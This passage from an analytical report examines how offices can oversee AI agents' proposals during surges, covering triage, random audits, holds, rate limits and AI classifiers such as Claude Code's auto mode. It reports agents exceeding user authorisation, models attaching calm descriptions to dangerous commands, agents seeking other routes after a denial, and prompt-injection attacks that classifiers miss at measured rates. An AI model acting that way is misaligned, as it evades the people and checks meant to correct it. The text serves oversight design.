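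The inspector general had expected the year's total to pass 60,000, but Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, reports that it had passed 100,000 by mid-November. If 62% of those entries fell within the three classes, as in the first two months, the analysts would have had about 62,000 to process, compared with their record of 42,000. They may manage more now that they produce fewer scores, but the rule may need to be narrowed again.

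A critic writing for the legal and policy site Just Security warned of a two-tier system in which companies fill the gaps with their own differing judgments. Volerion's check shows how far such judgments can differ. NIST rated the severity of one flaw in an IBM web server 9.1 out of 10, while IBM rated it 7.7 and Volerion 4.4. A security team that reviewed only flaws above 9 would have examined this one only if it used NIST's score.

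Sorting flaws by type, for example by whether the program controls access to data, has an advantage over a statistical risk score because it does not depend on how well a model copes with unfamiliar conditions. An office that reviews AI proposals could similarly examine every deletion of records and allow routine disconnections without review. But a crisis can change the stakes of an action within a class, as with disconnecting the hospital laptop that is running a scanner.

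### Random checks of what nobody reads

Reviewers see only the proposals a triage rule selects, so they don't see the bad ones it misses. When the risk score in the example works, reviewers stop about 4.4 bad proposals an hour and 2.0 get through. When it fails, they stop only 1.7 and 4.7 get through. Reviewers would also refuse fewer proposals if the AI system had improved, and they can tell the two explanations apart only by checking proposals outside the top 100.

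An office can check this by reviewing a random sample of the low-scoring proposals. If it checks n proposals and a share p of the unread proposals are bad, the chance of finding at least one bad proposal is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives the result for 50 checks.

| State of the risk score and the AI system | Bad proposals among the unread | Chance that 50 checks find at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Score works | 0.6% | 25% |
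| Score no better than chance | 2% | 64% |
| Score no better than chance, and the AI system's error rate has tripled | 6% | 95% |

These figures apply only if reviewers recognise every bad proposal they examine. If they recognise 86%, as in the example, the chances in the last two rows fall to 58% and 93%.

Finding no errors in 50 checks is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 6%, but weak evidence that it is below 2%. If the office raised an alarm whenever it found at least three errors in 50 checks, it would raise a false alarm about 8% of the time when the rate was 2%, and it would miss a rate of 6% about 42% of the time. More checks would give a more precise estimate, and the office can accumulate them by keeping a running total across shifts.

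Fifty full checks take 300 minutes, half of the review time the desk has in an hour. Spreading them over five hours, at ten an hour, leaves time each hour for the 90 riskiest proposals. This lowers the catch rate by at most six points when the score is working. If the score has failed, about 23 bad proposals get through over the five hours with this delay, compared with 17 if reviewers had given every proposal equal time. An office that suspects its score has failed could do more of the checks in the first hour.

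Proposals for review have to be chosen at random. If reviewers pick whatever looks odd, they add a second risk score with its own blind spots. In Saketos and colleagues' model, random checks also give the learning system verdicts on accepted answers, which it would otherwise never receive. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving every expert some cases at random to compare them fairly, because a system that sends its hardest cases to its best expert makes that expert look worse than the others.

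The SBA could have reviewed a random sample of its batched loans. At the agency's pace of 15 minutes a file, one loan officer could have checked 50 files in about a day and a half. If 3% of the loans were fraudulent, the share the agency later estimated for its two pandemic programmes together, the sample would have had a 78% chance of including at least one. If the rate was 17%, as the inspector general estimated, it would have included about eight or nine. A loan officer might not have recognised every stolen identity from the file, but several suspicious loans in such a small sample would have given the agency reason to question the batches within the first week.

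## Holding back proposals until people can review them

In the ten-reviewer example, triage leaves 220 of the 320 proposals unread every hour. The desk can let them proceed, drop them, or replace them with a smaller step that people can undo later, such as moving files to a locked folder instead of deleting them. It can also *hold* them, which means postponing each action until someone has reviewed it. A hold also postpones the choice among the other options, because some proposals may still be unread when time runs out. The *timeout default* is what happens to those proposals.

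### When nobody answers

Programs that run AI agents already have defaults for when a person doesn't respond to a request for approval. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes three options. The program can refuse the action after a fixed time, which keeps the work moving but decides for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the person but stalls the work, or it can wait and send one reminder. Four of the five tools Joshi observed wait without limit, according to notes from manual testing.

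During a surge, leaving a proposal waiting indefinitely can amount to refusing it, although nobody decided to. If an agent works at night when nobody is there to answer, Joshi would have the program refuse at once and tell the agent why. An agent told only "denied" may look for another way to do the same thing, though Joshi leaves open whether agents do this.

Other designs also keep unanswered proposals from taking effect. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether a timeout cancels an action or leaves it on hold. Its examples of actions that should wait for a person include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system in which a timeout counts as a rejection. A rejected action still uses up a fifth of the budget reserved for it, so an agent that floods its reviewers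 would run down its own budget.

Proposals can go out of date while they wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the details of a held action and resumes it from the same point, so nothing in it can change between the request and the approval. The *Right to History* system instead submits the action again and rechecks the agent's permissions, which may have changed during the wait. Neither method would reveal that a radiographer has connected the suspicious laptop to a scanner in the past two hours, so a reviewer who opens an old proposal needs current facts as well as the original request.

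*Agent-First Tool API* also lets an agent carry on with other tasks while one action waits, so a delay holds up less work. But an agent that stops until someone answers can have only one proposal open at a time, so forty such agents could never have more than 40 proposals waiting, which the ten reviewers would clear in 24 minutes. Agents that carry on have no such limit, and they may build later work on an action that a reviewer then refuses.

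### Sorting by reversibility and delay

Automatically refusing a proposal that no one reviews in time is a sensible default for deleting a hospital's records, but a bad one for disconnecting a hacked computer. An office can choose the default by asking whether people could undo the action and whether waiting would do harm. The table applies these questions to the hospital desk.

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting does serious harm |
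|---|---|---|
| **People can undo the action** | Hold it, or let it proceed and check a sample later (locking an unused account) | Let it proceed and review it afterwards (disconnecting an infected office computer) |
| **Nobody can undo the action** | Hold it, and drop it if nobody reviews it in time (deleting old backups) | Take a reversible step now and review the rest first (cutting a hacked server off from the network before deciding whether to wipe it) |

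Some urgent actions, such as giving a patient a drug, have no reversible substitute. For those, the office has to weigh the harm of a mistake against the harm of waiting.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions in a similar way, by how reversible they are and how much damage a wrong one could do. The software blocks forbidden actions, approves low-risk ones automatically and sends only the rest to a person. Misclassifying an action can let a dangerous one through or block a safe one. Broad classes block too many safe actions, while narrow ones take a lot of work to maintain.

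The sorting should depend on an action's consequences, because a command can be easier to undo than its effects. Reconnecting the laptop takes a minute but does not help a patient whose scan the disconnection interrupted. Undoing mistakes also takes people's time. Two hundred wrongly locked accounts mean two hundred phone calls. Money paid out in error can be hard to recover, as the pandemic's disaster loans showed.

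The AI system should not classify its own actions. Joshi warns that a model can attach a calm description to a dangerous command and recommends that approval requests show the program's own warning first.

Some held proposals can be released without a person. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts replacing passwords or keys outside the usual maintenance window. This may be legitimate, but the system doesn't yet have enough evidence to decide, so it suspends the action until it gets more or a person steps in. If a maintenance record explained the timing, the system could release the action without using a reviewer's time.

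### A rule for when to hold

An office should hold a proposal when the expected harm that a proper review would prevent exceeds the cost of the delay:

p × L × (c₁ − c₀) > D

Here p is the probability that the proposal is bad, and L is the loss if a bad proposal takes effect. The catch rate is c₁ with a proper review and c₀ without the hold. D is the average loss from the delay across good and bad proposals.

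Suppose a proposal has a 2% chance of causing a loss of $100,000. A full six-minute review catches 86% of bad proposals and a hurried one catches 47%, a difference of about 40 percentage points. Holding the proposal for a full review therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.02 × $100,000 × 0.40 = $800, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that. The table changes one assumption at a time.

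| Change to the example | Most that the delay may cost |
|---|---|
| None | $800 |
| Nobody would look at the proposal without the hold | about $1,700 |
| The AI system's error rate triples to 6% | $2,400 |
| People can undo the mistake for $2,000 | $16 |

If each hour of delay costs $100, the original proposal is worth holding for up to eight hours. At $1,000 an hour, the limit is 48 minutes.

The length of the queue determines how long a hold lasts. If the ten reviewers take six minutes on each proposal, the wait for new arrivals grows by about 2.2 hours with every hour of the surge and passes eight hours after roughly 3 hours and 40 minutes. At $100 an hour, the desk should then stop holding everything and fully review only the proposals that would benefit most, perhaps using a risk score to estimate p.

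Holding a proposal also makes sense only if people eventually review it in full. In a surge that lasts for weeks, most held proposals will never get that review, so the office should compare letting them proceed with dropping them.

The losses are the hardest to estimate. If the $100,000 is wrong by a factor of ten, so is the $800. The rule can still separate an action that might cost $2,000 from one that might cost $1 million, which is often all the office needs. The rule also undervalues a hold when many bad proposals share a cause, because a reviewer who recognises the problem in the first few can stop the others only if they have not taken effect.

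### Limiting proposals at the source

An office can also limit how many proposals its AI systems make, which a hold does not do. Under the framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026, each organisation would limit a reviewer's load to the most they can sustain, with separate limits for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow its agents down, pause the low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers. To spot problems early, the organisation would track how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch.

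Reid and colleagues leave the number to each organisation. If every proposal needed a full review, the number for the ten reviewers would be ten proposals an hour each. Pausing an agent must also stop any helper agents it has started, because they can otherwise keep running after it stops.

*Flow-by-Flow* proposes limits for institutions that anyone can send work to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. Its author, Naito, wants to protect reviewers without screening submissions by content, because an AI screener could be wrong and a human one would use up the time the limits are meant to save. Each identified submitter would get an allowance, and the institution would cap its reviewers' total time, for example at 100 hours a week. It would use its own records to set the cap a safe margin below the workload at which errors begin to rise.

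A score would also measure how far a submission exceeds the usual length, number of references and similar features. A patent application with twice the median amount of text, claims and references would score 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. People whose submissions exceeded the limits would have to spend time to send them. In Naito's illustration, someone whose submission scored eight times the permitted level would wait sixteen hours at an office that checks identity. He uses this to show that a limit can be effective without anyone judging content and without letting rich submitters pay a fee instead. He does not recommend it as it stands, because it would be hardest on disabled people and people who live far away.

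People can also flood a review desk on purpose. Limits that ignore content still work against this, because they restrict how much anyone can submit and don't require reviewers to tell hostile submissions from honest ones.

Naito replies to seven common objections.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| More accurate AI will make review easier | Some errors will remain, and better AI may produce more output that people have to deal with |
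| AI can check AI | If a person is accountable, someone must still check the checker |
| Institutions can hire more reviewers | Hiring adds capacity at a steady pace at best, while submissions can grow by a percentage every year |
| Submitters can disclose that they used AI | Nobody can verify this at scale, so reviewers must still suspect every submission |
| Everyone has a right to submit | That right does not include immediate processing |
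| Rich submitters will get round the limits | They will, but every extra submission will cost them something |
| Superficial review is acceptable if AI makes fewer errors than people | The number of serious failures matters, and it rises if volume grows faster than the error rate falls |

The last reply is the strongest. If AI triples the number of applications to an agency and better screening halves its error rate, the agency still approves 50% more harmful applications than before. The reply about hiring is less relevant to emergencies because it concerns growth over many years. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff delays overload by only 2.6 years, but a reserve of trained reviewers might be enough for a week-long surge.

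A cap on review time protects reviewers however many proposals arrive, but it does not stop the backlog from growing. Naito accepts that an institution might then have to ration reviews openly, with quotas or a lottery, and prioritize urgent kinds of case. He argues that overload rations reviews anyway, through unannounced delays and careless checking. In his simulation, the limits and the score together delayed overload by a median of three years. However, he assumed the inputs, and most of the benefit disappeared if submitters learned to beat the score within about six years.

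An office that runs its own AI agents can limit them more easily because it can set each agent's allowance directly, without identity checks or waiting rooms. The agents may still respond as Naito expects applicants to, by putting more into each submission. An agent limited to ten proposals an hour could pack ten commands into each one, so the office should limit the time that proposals take to review, not just their number.

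### Stock markets that stop for fifteen minutes

Stock exchanges have long used pauses agreed in advance. After US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, the exchanges introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that stop trading when prices fall too far. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes at 13%. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and not after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

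The 7% halt took effect on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes without anyone having to decide it was safe.

The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices became less volatile after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator wrote the report, with advice from large trading firms, so they were judging their own mechanism. They mainly compared the four days with calmer ones, and that comparison cannot show what would have happened without a halt. The index also fell further after each halt, to between 8%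 and 12% below the previous close.

Critics worry about a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell as prices approach the threshold for a halt because they fear being unable to sell during it. The WFE, a trade group for stock exchanges, found the opposite in March 2020: traders held back just before the halts, and selling pressure eased afterwards. Investment Executive reports that, in the same research, the gap between buying and selling prices widened after the halts, which makes trading more expensive. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. A magnet effect would produce that pattern, but so would a panic that was worsening for other reasons.

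Older evidence is also mixed. *Critical Market Crashes* notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This does not show that the breakers caused the losses, but it is a reason not to expect a pause to remove the cause of a crisis.

The simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) suggests that a trading pause can help by letting mistaken orders and automatic sales run out, so fewer are left to push prices down when trading resumes. AI agents may not run out of proposals during a pause. If they kept working through a 15-minute pause at the crisis rate, they would add 80 proposals to the queue, while the ten reviewers could properly examine only 25. A pause for AI proposals therefore has to stop the agents from proposing as well as from acting.

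### Who may lift a hold

If an AI system proposes sending oxygen to a ward that is running out, people could die while the proposal is held, and 98% of the proposals in the example are sound. The hold-or-proceed rule allows for this by letting a proposal through when delay would do great harm. *Flow-by-Flow* recounts a mistaken hold from 2020, when the World Health Organization paused part of a major drug trial because of a paper whose data nobody could verify and which was later retracted.

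Managers, like reviewers, notice the harm from a delay sooner than the harm from a wrong approval, so the pressure to lift a hold grows as the queue gets longer. That pressure is greatest when a hurried review would catch the fewest errors, and perhaps when the AI system is least reliable.

Setting the rule beforehand relieves some of this pressure. The official inquiry into the 1987 crash, quoted by the MWCB Working Group, argued that markets under enough strain will stop anyway, through chaos and system failure, so it is better to plan the stop. The same applies to a review desk, because when nobody can clear the queue, proposals are held up without a plan.

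A desk could start a hold automatically when its load passes a set level, such as 15 proposals an hour per reviewer. It can count proposals as easily as exchanges track an index, but nobody can measure in the moment how much harm the next approval will do. Automatic triggers are also faster than manual ones. In March 2020, staff at CME, a futures exchange, halted trading manually after hearing of each stock market halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in total during the four delays.

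The first version of such a rule will probably be wrong. In October 1997, US trading halted after prices fell 4.5%, then closed for the day after they had fallen about 7%. Regulators' staff judged the thresholds far too low, and the exchanges raised the first one to 10%. In May 2010, prices fell about 9% within minutes without reaching that threshold, which the exchanges later lowered to 7%. Both times, they changed the rule only after the event. They also rehearse the halts several times a year, and a review desk could rehearse with a simulated surge.

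Some holds will still need to be lifted early, and the office should decide beforehand who can do this. The AI system must not be able to lift them itself. Joshi requires programs to store standing permissions only where the model cannot write to them. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to have the authority to stop agents and undo their actions, so anyone at the desk should be able to start a hold.

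Lifting a hold calls for more caution. An office could reserve that power for someone who understands the work but is not responsible for the length of the queue, and let them lift the hold for only one kind of action at a time, for an hour at most. In the hospital, the duty doctor might release proposals that move oxygen while keeping those that delete records on hold. The office would also have to name a deputy in case nobody can reach that person.

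## Using AI systems as reviewers

Holding a proposal postpones its review but doesn't add reviewers. A second AI system might do the reviewing, because an office that receives four times as many proposals can run four times as many automated checks, and software doesn't tire. In Anthropic's tester study, the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, while people stopped 13.6%. If it did equally well on the ten-reviewer desk's proposals, about 0.7 bad ones an hour would get through in the crisis, compared with 3.4 for ten hurried people.

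Supporters add that automated review should be compared with how people actually review. Anthropic points out that permission prompts often interrupt developers in the middle of other work. The software company Gusto adopted the automated check because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks altogether, and for a team like that even a fallible check is an improvement.

### How auto mode divides the work

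Claude Code's version of this arrangement is *auto mode*. Most file reading and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without a check, since people can review the edits later. The user's rules decide some other actions in advance, though auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program. Most of the remaining actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to block them.

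Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an AI reviewer that checks actions in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it considers the action again and reasons in writing. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless actions, and the second reduced that to 0.4%.

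The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the verdict. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it is trying to cancel.

By default, the auto mode classifier blocks actions such as mass deletion of stored data, changes to live systems and commands that switch off a safety guard. Users can clear most blocks by naming the exact action. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it to overwrite a shared branch, but asking for that overwrite by name does. Sending private code or passwords to an outside destination is a *hard deny*, which the classifier should never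 approve, whatever the user says. To do it, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts asking the user for permission again. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the requested action. In automated runs with nobody to ask, the agent carries on without running the blocked action. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier gives no verdict, including when it times out.

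People can step in earlier by writing a rule that certain commands, such as publishing code, always need their approval. A request made in conversation, such as telling the agent to wait for a review before deploying, is less dependable. The classifier enforces it by rereading the conversation, but the program may lose the message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic's documentation recommends a written deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

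Apart from those rules, auto mode refers actions to people mainly when the classifier has blocked them. A dangerous action that the classifier allows goes ahead without anyone seeing it, so the miss rate matters more than how well people handle the blocked ones.

### How often the classifier misses

In Anthropic's own comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more than twice as common with manual approval (6.3%) as in auto mode (2.4%). The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

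Using an AI model to grade the harm may favour auto mode. The classifier has already removed many harmful actions that a language model can recognise, so the grader may overlook a larger share of the remaining harm than it does in manually approved sessions, which had no such filter. Having people check a random sample from both groups could show how much this matters.

During a two-week pilot with Anthropic, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier meant to catch them, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had seen, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Apollo kept secret, the new version caught about half of the attacks the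 old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The improvement therefore extended to new attacks, but these came from the same testers and may have resembled the old ones.

Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions could make an agent leak data or commit fraud. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models without it, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. The benefit of a reviewing system was clearer for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With full access, 19% of attacks succeeded, compared with about 6% in Auto-review mode. Anthropic commissioned this test of its competitor, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

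The least favourable figure comes from Anthropic's own engineers, who collected 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised and found that the classifier missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to overwriting a branch's history.

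Those 52 cases also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test could not include harm that nobody noticed. The engineers say auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who check every action carefully, and Anthropic still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020, YouTube reduced the number of staff in its offices to protect them from Covid-19 and announced that its machine-learning systems would start removing some videos without human review. Normally, these systems flag videos that may break YouTube's rules, and people then decide whether to remove them. According to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. Unlike the SBA, which had too many applications, YouTube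 had lost reviewers.

It chose to remove more videos and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what the remaining staff could check, which would have kept decisions accurate but left more harmful videos online. It relaxed its accuracy standards furthest for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. To limit the damage, it generally did not issue strikes (penalties against a creator's account) for removals that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals.

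| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos restored after appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The number of removals comes from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, the number of appeals from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*, and the number of restored videos from The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI*.

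Restored videos rose from 0.7% of removals to 1.4%. The true share of wrong removals was probably higher, because creators appealed fewer than 3% of removals and some probably didn't bother to appeal wrong ones. But the 50% success rate of appeals would overstate the share of wrong removals overall, since creators with a good case are more likely to appeal. The doubling of removals may also exaggerate the effect of automation. Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020) gives almost 9 million removals for the same months of 2019, so removals in 2020 were only about 27% higher.

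Appeals worked as triage, with the people affected choosing the cases. The company removed about 125,000 videos a day, and reviewers received about 3,600 appeals. Appeals work when the person harmed will notice the mistake and the office can reverse it. They would work much worse for a deleted medical record or a missile strike. They also don't help reviewers find harmful videos that the software left online.

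By September, YouTube was bringing back more human reviewers, according to Tubefilter (2020), which cites comments by YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, to the Financial Times. *Filtering 'inappropriate' content is still a challenge for AI* (2020) reproduces the newspaper's headline, according to which the machines had "over-censored borderline content". YouTube still used software to find videos, and automated systems had first flagged 93% of the 4.4 million it removed in April–June 2022, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines implementation update for Q2 2022*.

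YouTube's account doesn't mention a second AI system that checked the first. The episode is therefore evidence about removing human review, but it doesn't show whether a separate AI reviewer would have caught the mistakes.

### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

The main objection to AI reviewers is that they may share the blind spots of the system they review. If two models learned from similar data, both may misjudge the same unusual case, and a crisis produces many unusual cases. Auto mode is open to this objection because its default classifier, Claude Sonnet 5, comes from the same developer as the agent.

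*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake. It compared 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if different companies had built them. When some models graded others, they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, because a grader accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

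Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of judges from one company.

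A simplified example shows what this could mean for review. Suppose a proposing model and a reviewing model each answer 8% of questions wrongly, and the reviewer objects whenever its own answer differs. If their errors were independent, the reviewer would catch 92% of the proposer's mistakes. With an error rate p and a correlation φ (phi), the chance that both are wrong is

p² + φp(1 − p) = 0.0064 + 0.56 × 0.0736 = 0.048

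That is 60% of the proposer's 8%, so the reviewer catches only about 40% of the mistakes.

An AI reviewer can do better if it answers a different question from the AI that proposes the action. Claude Code's agent works out how to finish a task, while the classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, without reading the agent's reasoning. This may be why the classifier caught 83% of the 52 real cases even though both models were versions of Claude.

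Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. The effective number of independent judges is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)φ)

so three judges with a correlation of 0.56 provide about as much independent information as 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and found that they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. But he estimated that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

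A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting did not always select it. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that passing doubtful cases from one kind of AI judge to another helped little, because both kinds made mistakes on the same cases.

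Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of small, freely available ones, but the small models were wrong about a third of the time. In the simplified example, a small model would catch about 55% of the strong model's mistakes but also object to a third of its correct answers, and people would have to deal with those objections. A reviewer with different information might be a better source of independence. For example, the hospital desk could learn more from one phone call to the ward than from five models reading the same log.

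These experiments show that models' errors overlap on ordinary questions, so agreement between two AI systems is not proof of safety. None of the experiments used data from a crisis, so they don't show whether errors become more alike under unfamiliar conditions.

Offices that rely on similar AI reviewers may also make the same mistakes. In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with less than 1% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any good judge would reject. But if many hospitals used similar reviewers, one bad proposal could pass at all of them on the same day, making the cascade in Christiano's scenario harder to stop.

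### When people take only the doubtful cases

An office can combine the two kinds of reviewer by letting an AI system screen every proposal and escalate the doubtful ones to people. The ten-reviewer example shows how much work that leaves for them. Suppose the screen performs like the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, which flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and caught 93.4% of the 52 dangerous ones. Those rates come from coding, so they are only an illustration. Suppose also that escalated cases are harder and take 15 minutes to review properly instead of 6.

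| Situation | Proposals per hour | Escalated per hour | Reviewers kept busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 80 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Crisis | 320 | 33 | 8.2 |
| Crisis, and the screen flags twice as many harmless proposals | 320 | 59 | 14.8 |
| Crisis, and it flags four times as many | 320 | 113 | 28.2 |

With the screen, ten reviewers can handle the fourfold surge that would otherwise overwhelm them, but not if the screen also starts escalating twice the share of actions. This could easily happen, because an emergency makes routine actions look strange. Auto mode's classifier treats unfamiliar destinations as external, and according to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean it lacks information about the user's systems. If a hospital moved its work to backup servers during an attack, the classifier might block many legitimate actions. Many sessions could then reach the limit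 of three blocks in a row and start asking people for approval at about the same time.

The office may also no longer have ten reviewers. On an ordinary day the escalations keep only two people busy, so a manager could reasonably cut the staff to three. In the crisis those three would have about 5.5 minutes for each escalated case. If the catch rate follows the same curve as before, stretched so that a 15-minute review still catches 86%, they would stop about 52% of the bad proposals that reach them. Counting the ones the screen misses, about 3.3 bad proposals an hour would get through, almost the same as the 3.4 for ten hurried reviewers with no AI screen. If the office had kept all ten reviewers, about 1.2 an hour would get through.

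An office can avoid this by staffing for the number of escalations it expects in a surge, allowing for a higher false-alarm rate. It could have the spare reviewers check randomly chosen ordinary proposals, which would keep them in practice and show what the screen is letting through. Raising the threshold for escalation during a surge would also reduce the load, but at the risk of missing more dangerous actions. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%.

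The AI reviewer can also become unavailable. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company sometimes turns auto mode off temporarily from its own servers, and new sessions then start in manual mode. If that happened during an emergency, all affected customers would simultaneously lose the review capacity that was supposed to grow with the volume, and their human reviewers would again have to handle every proposal.
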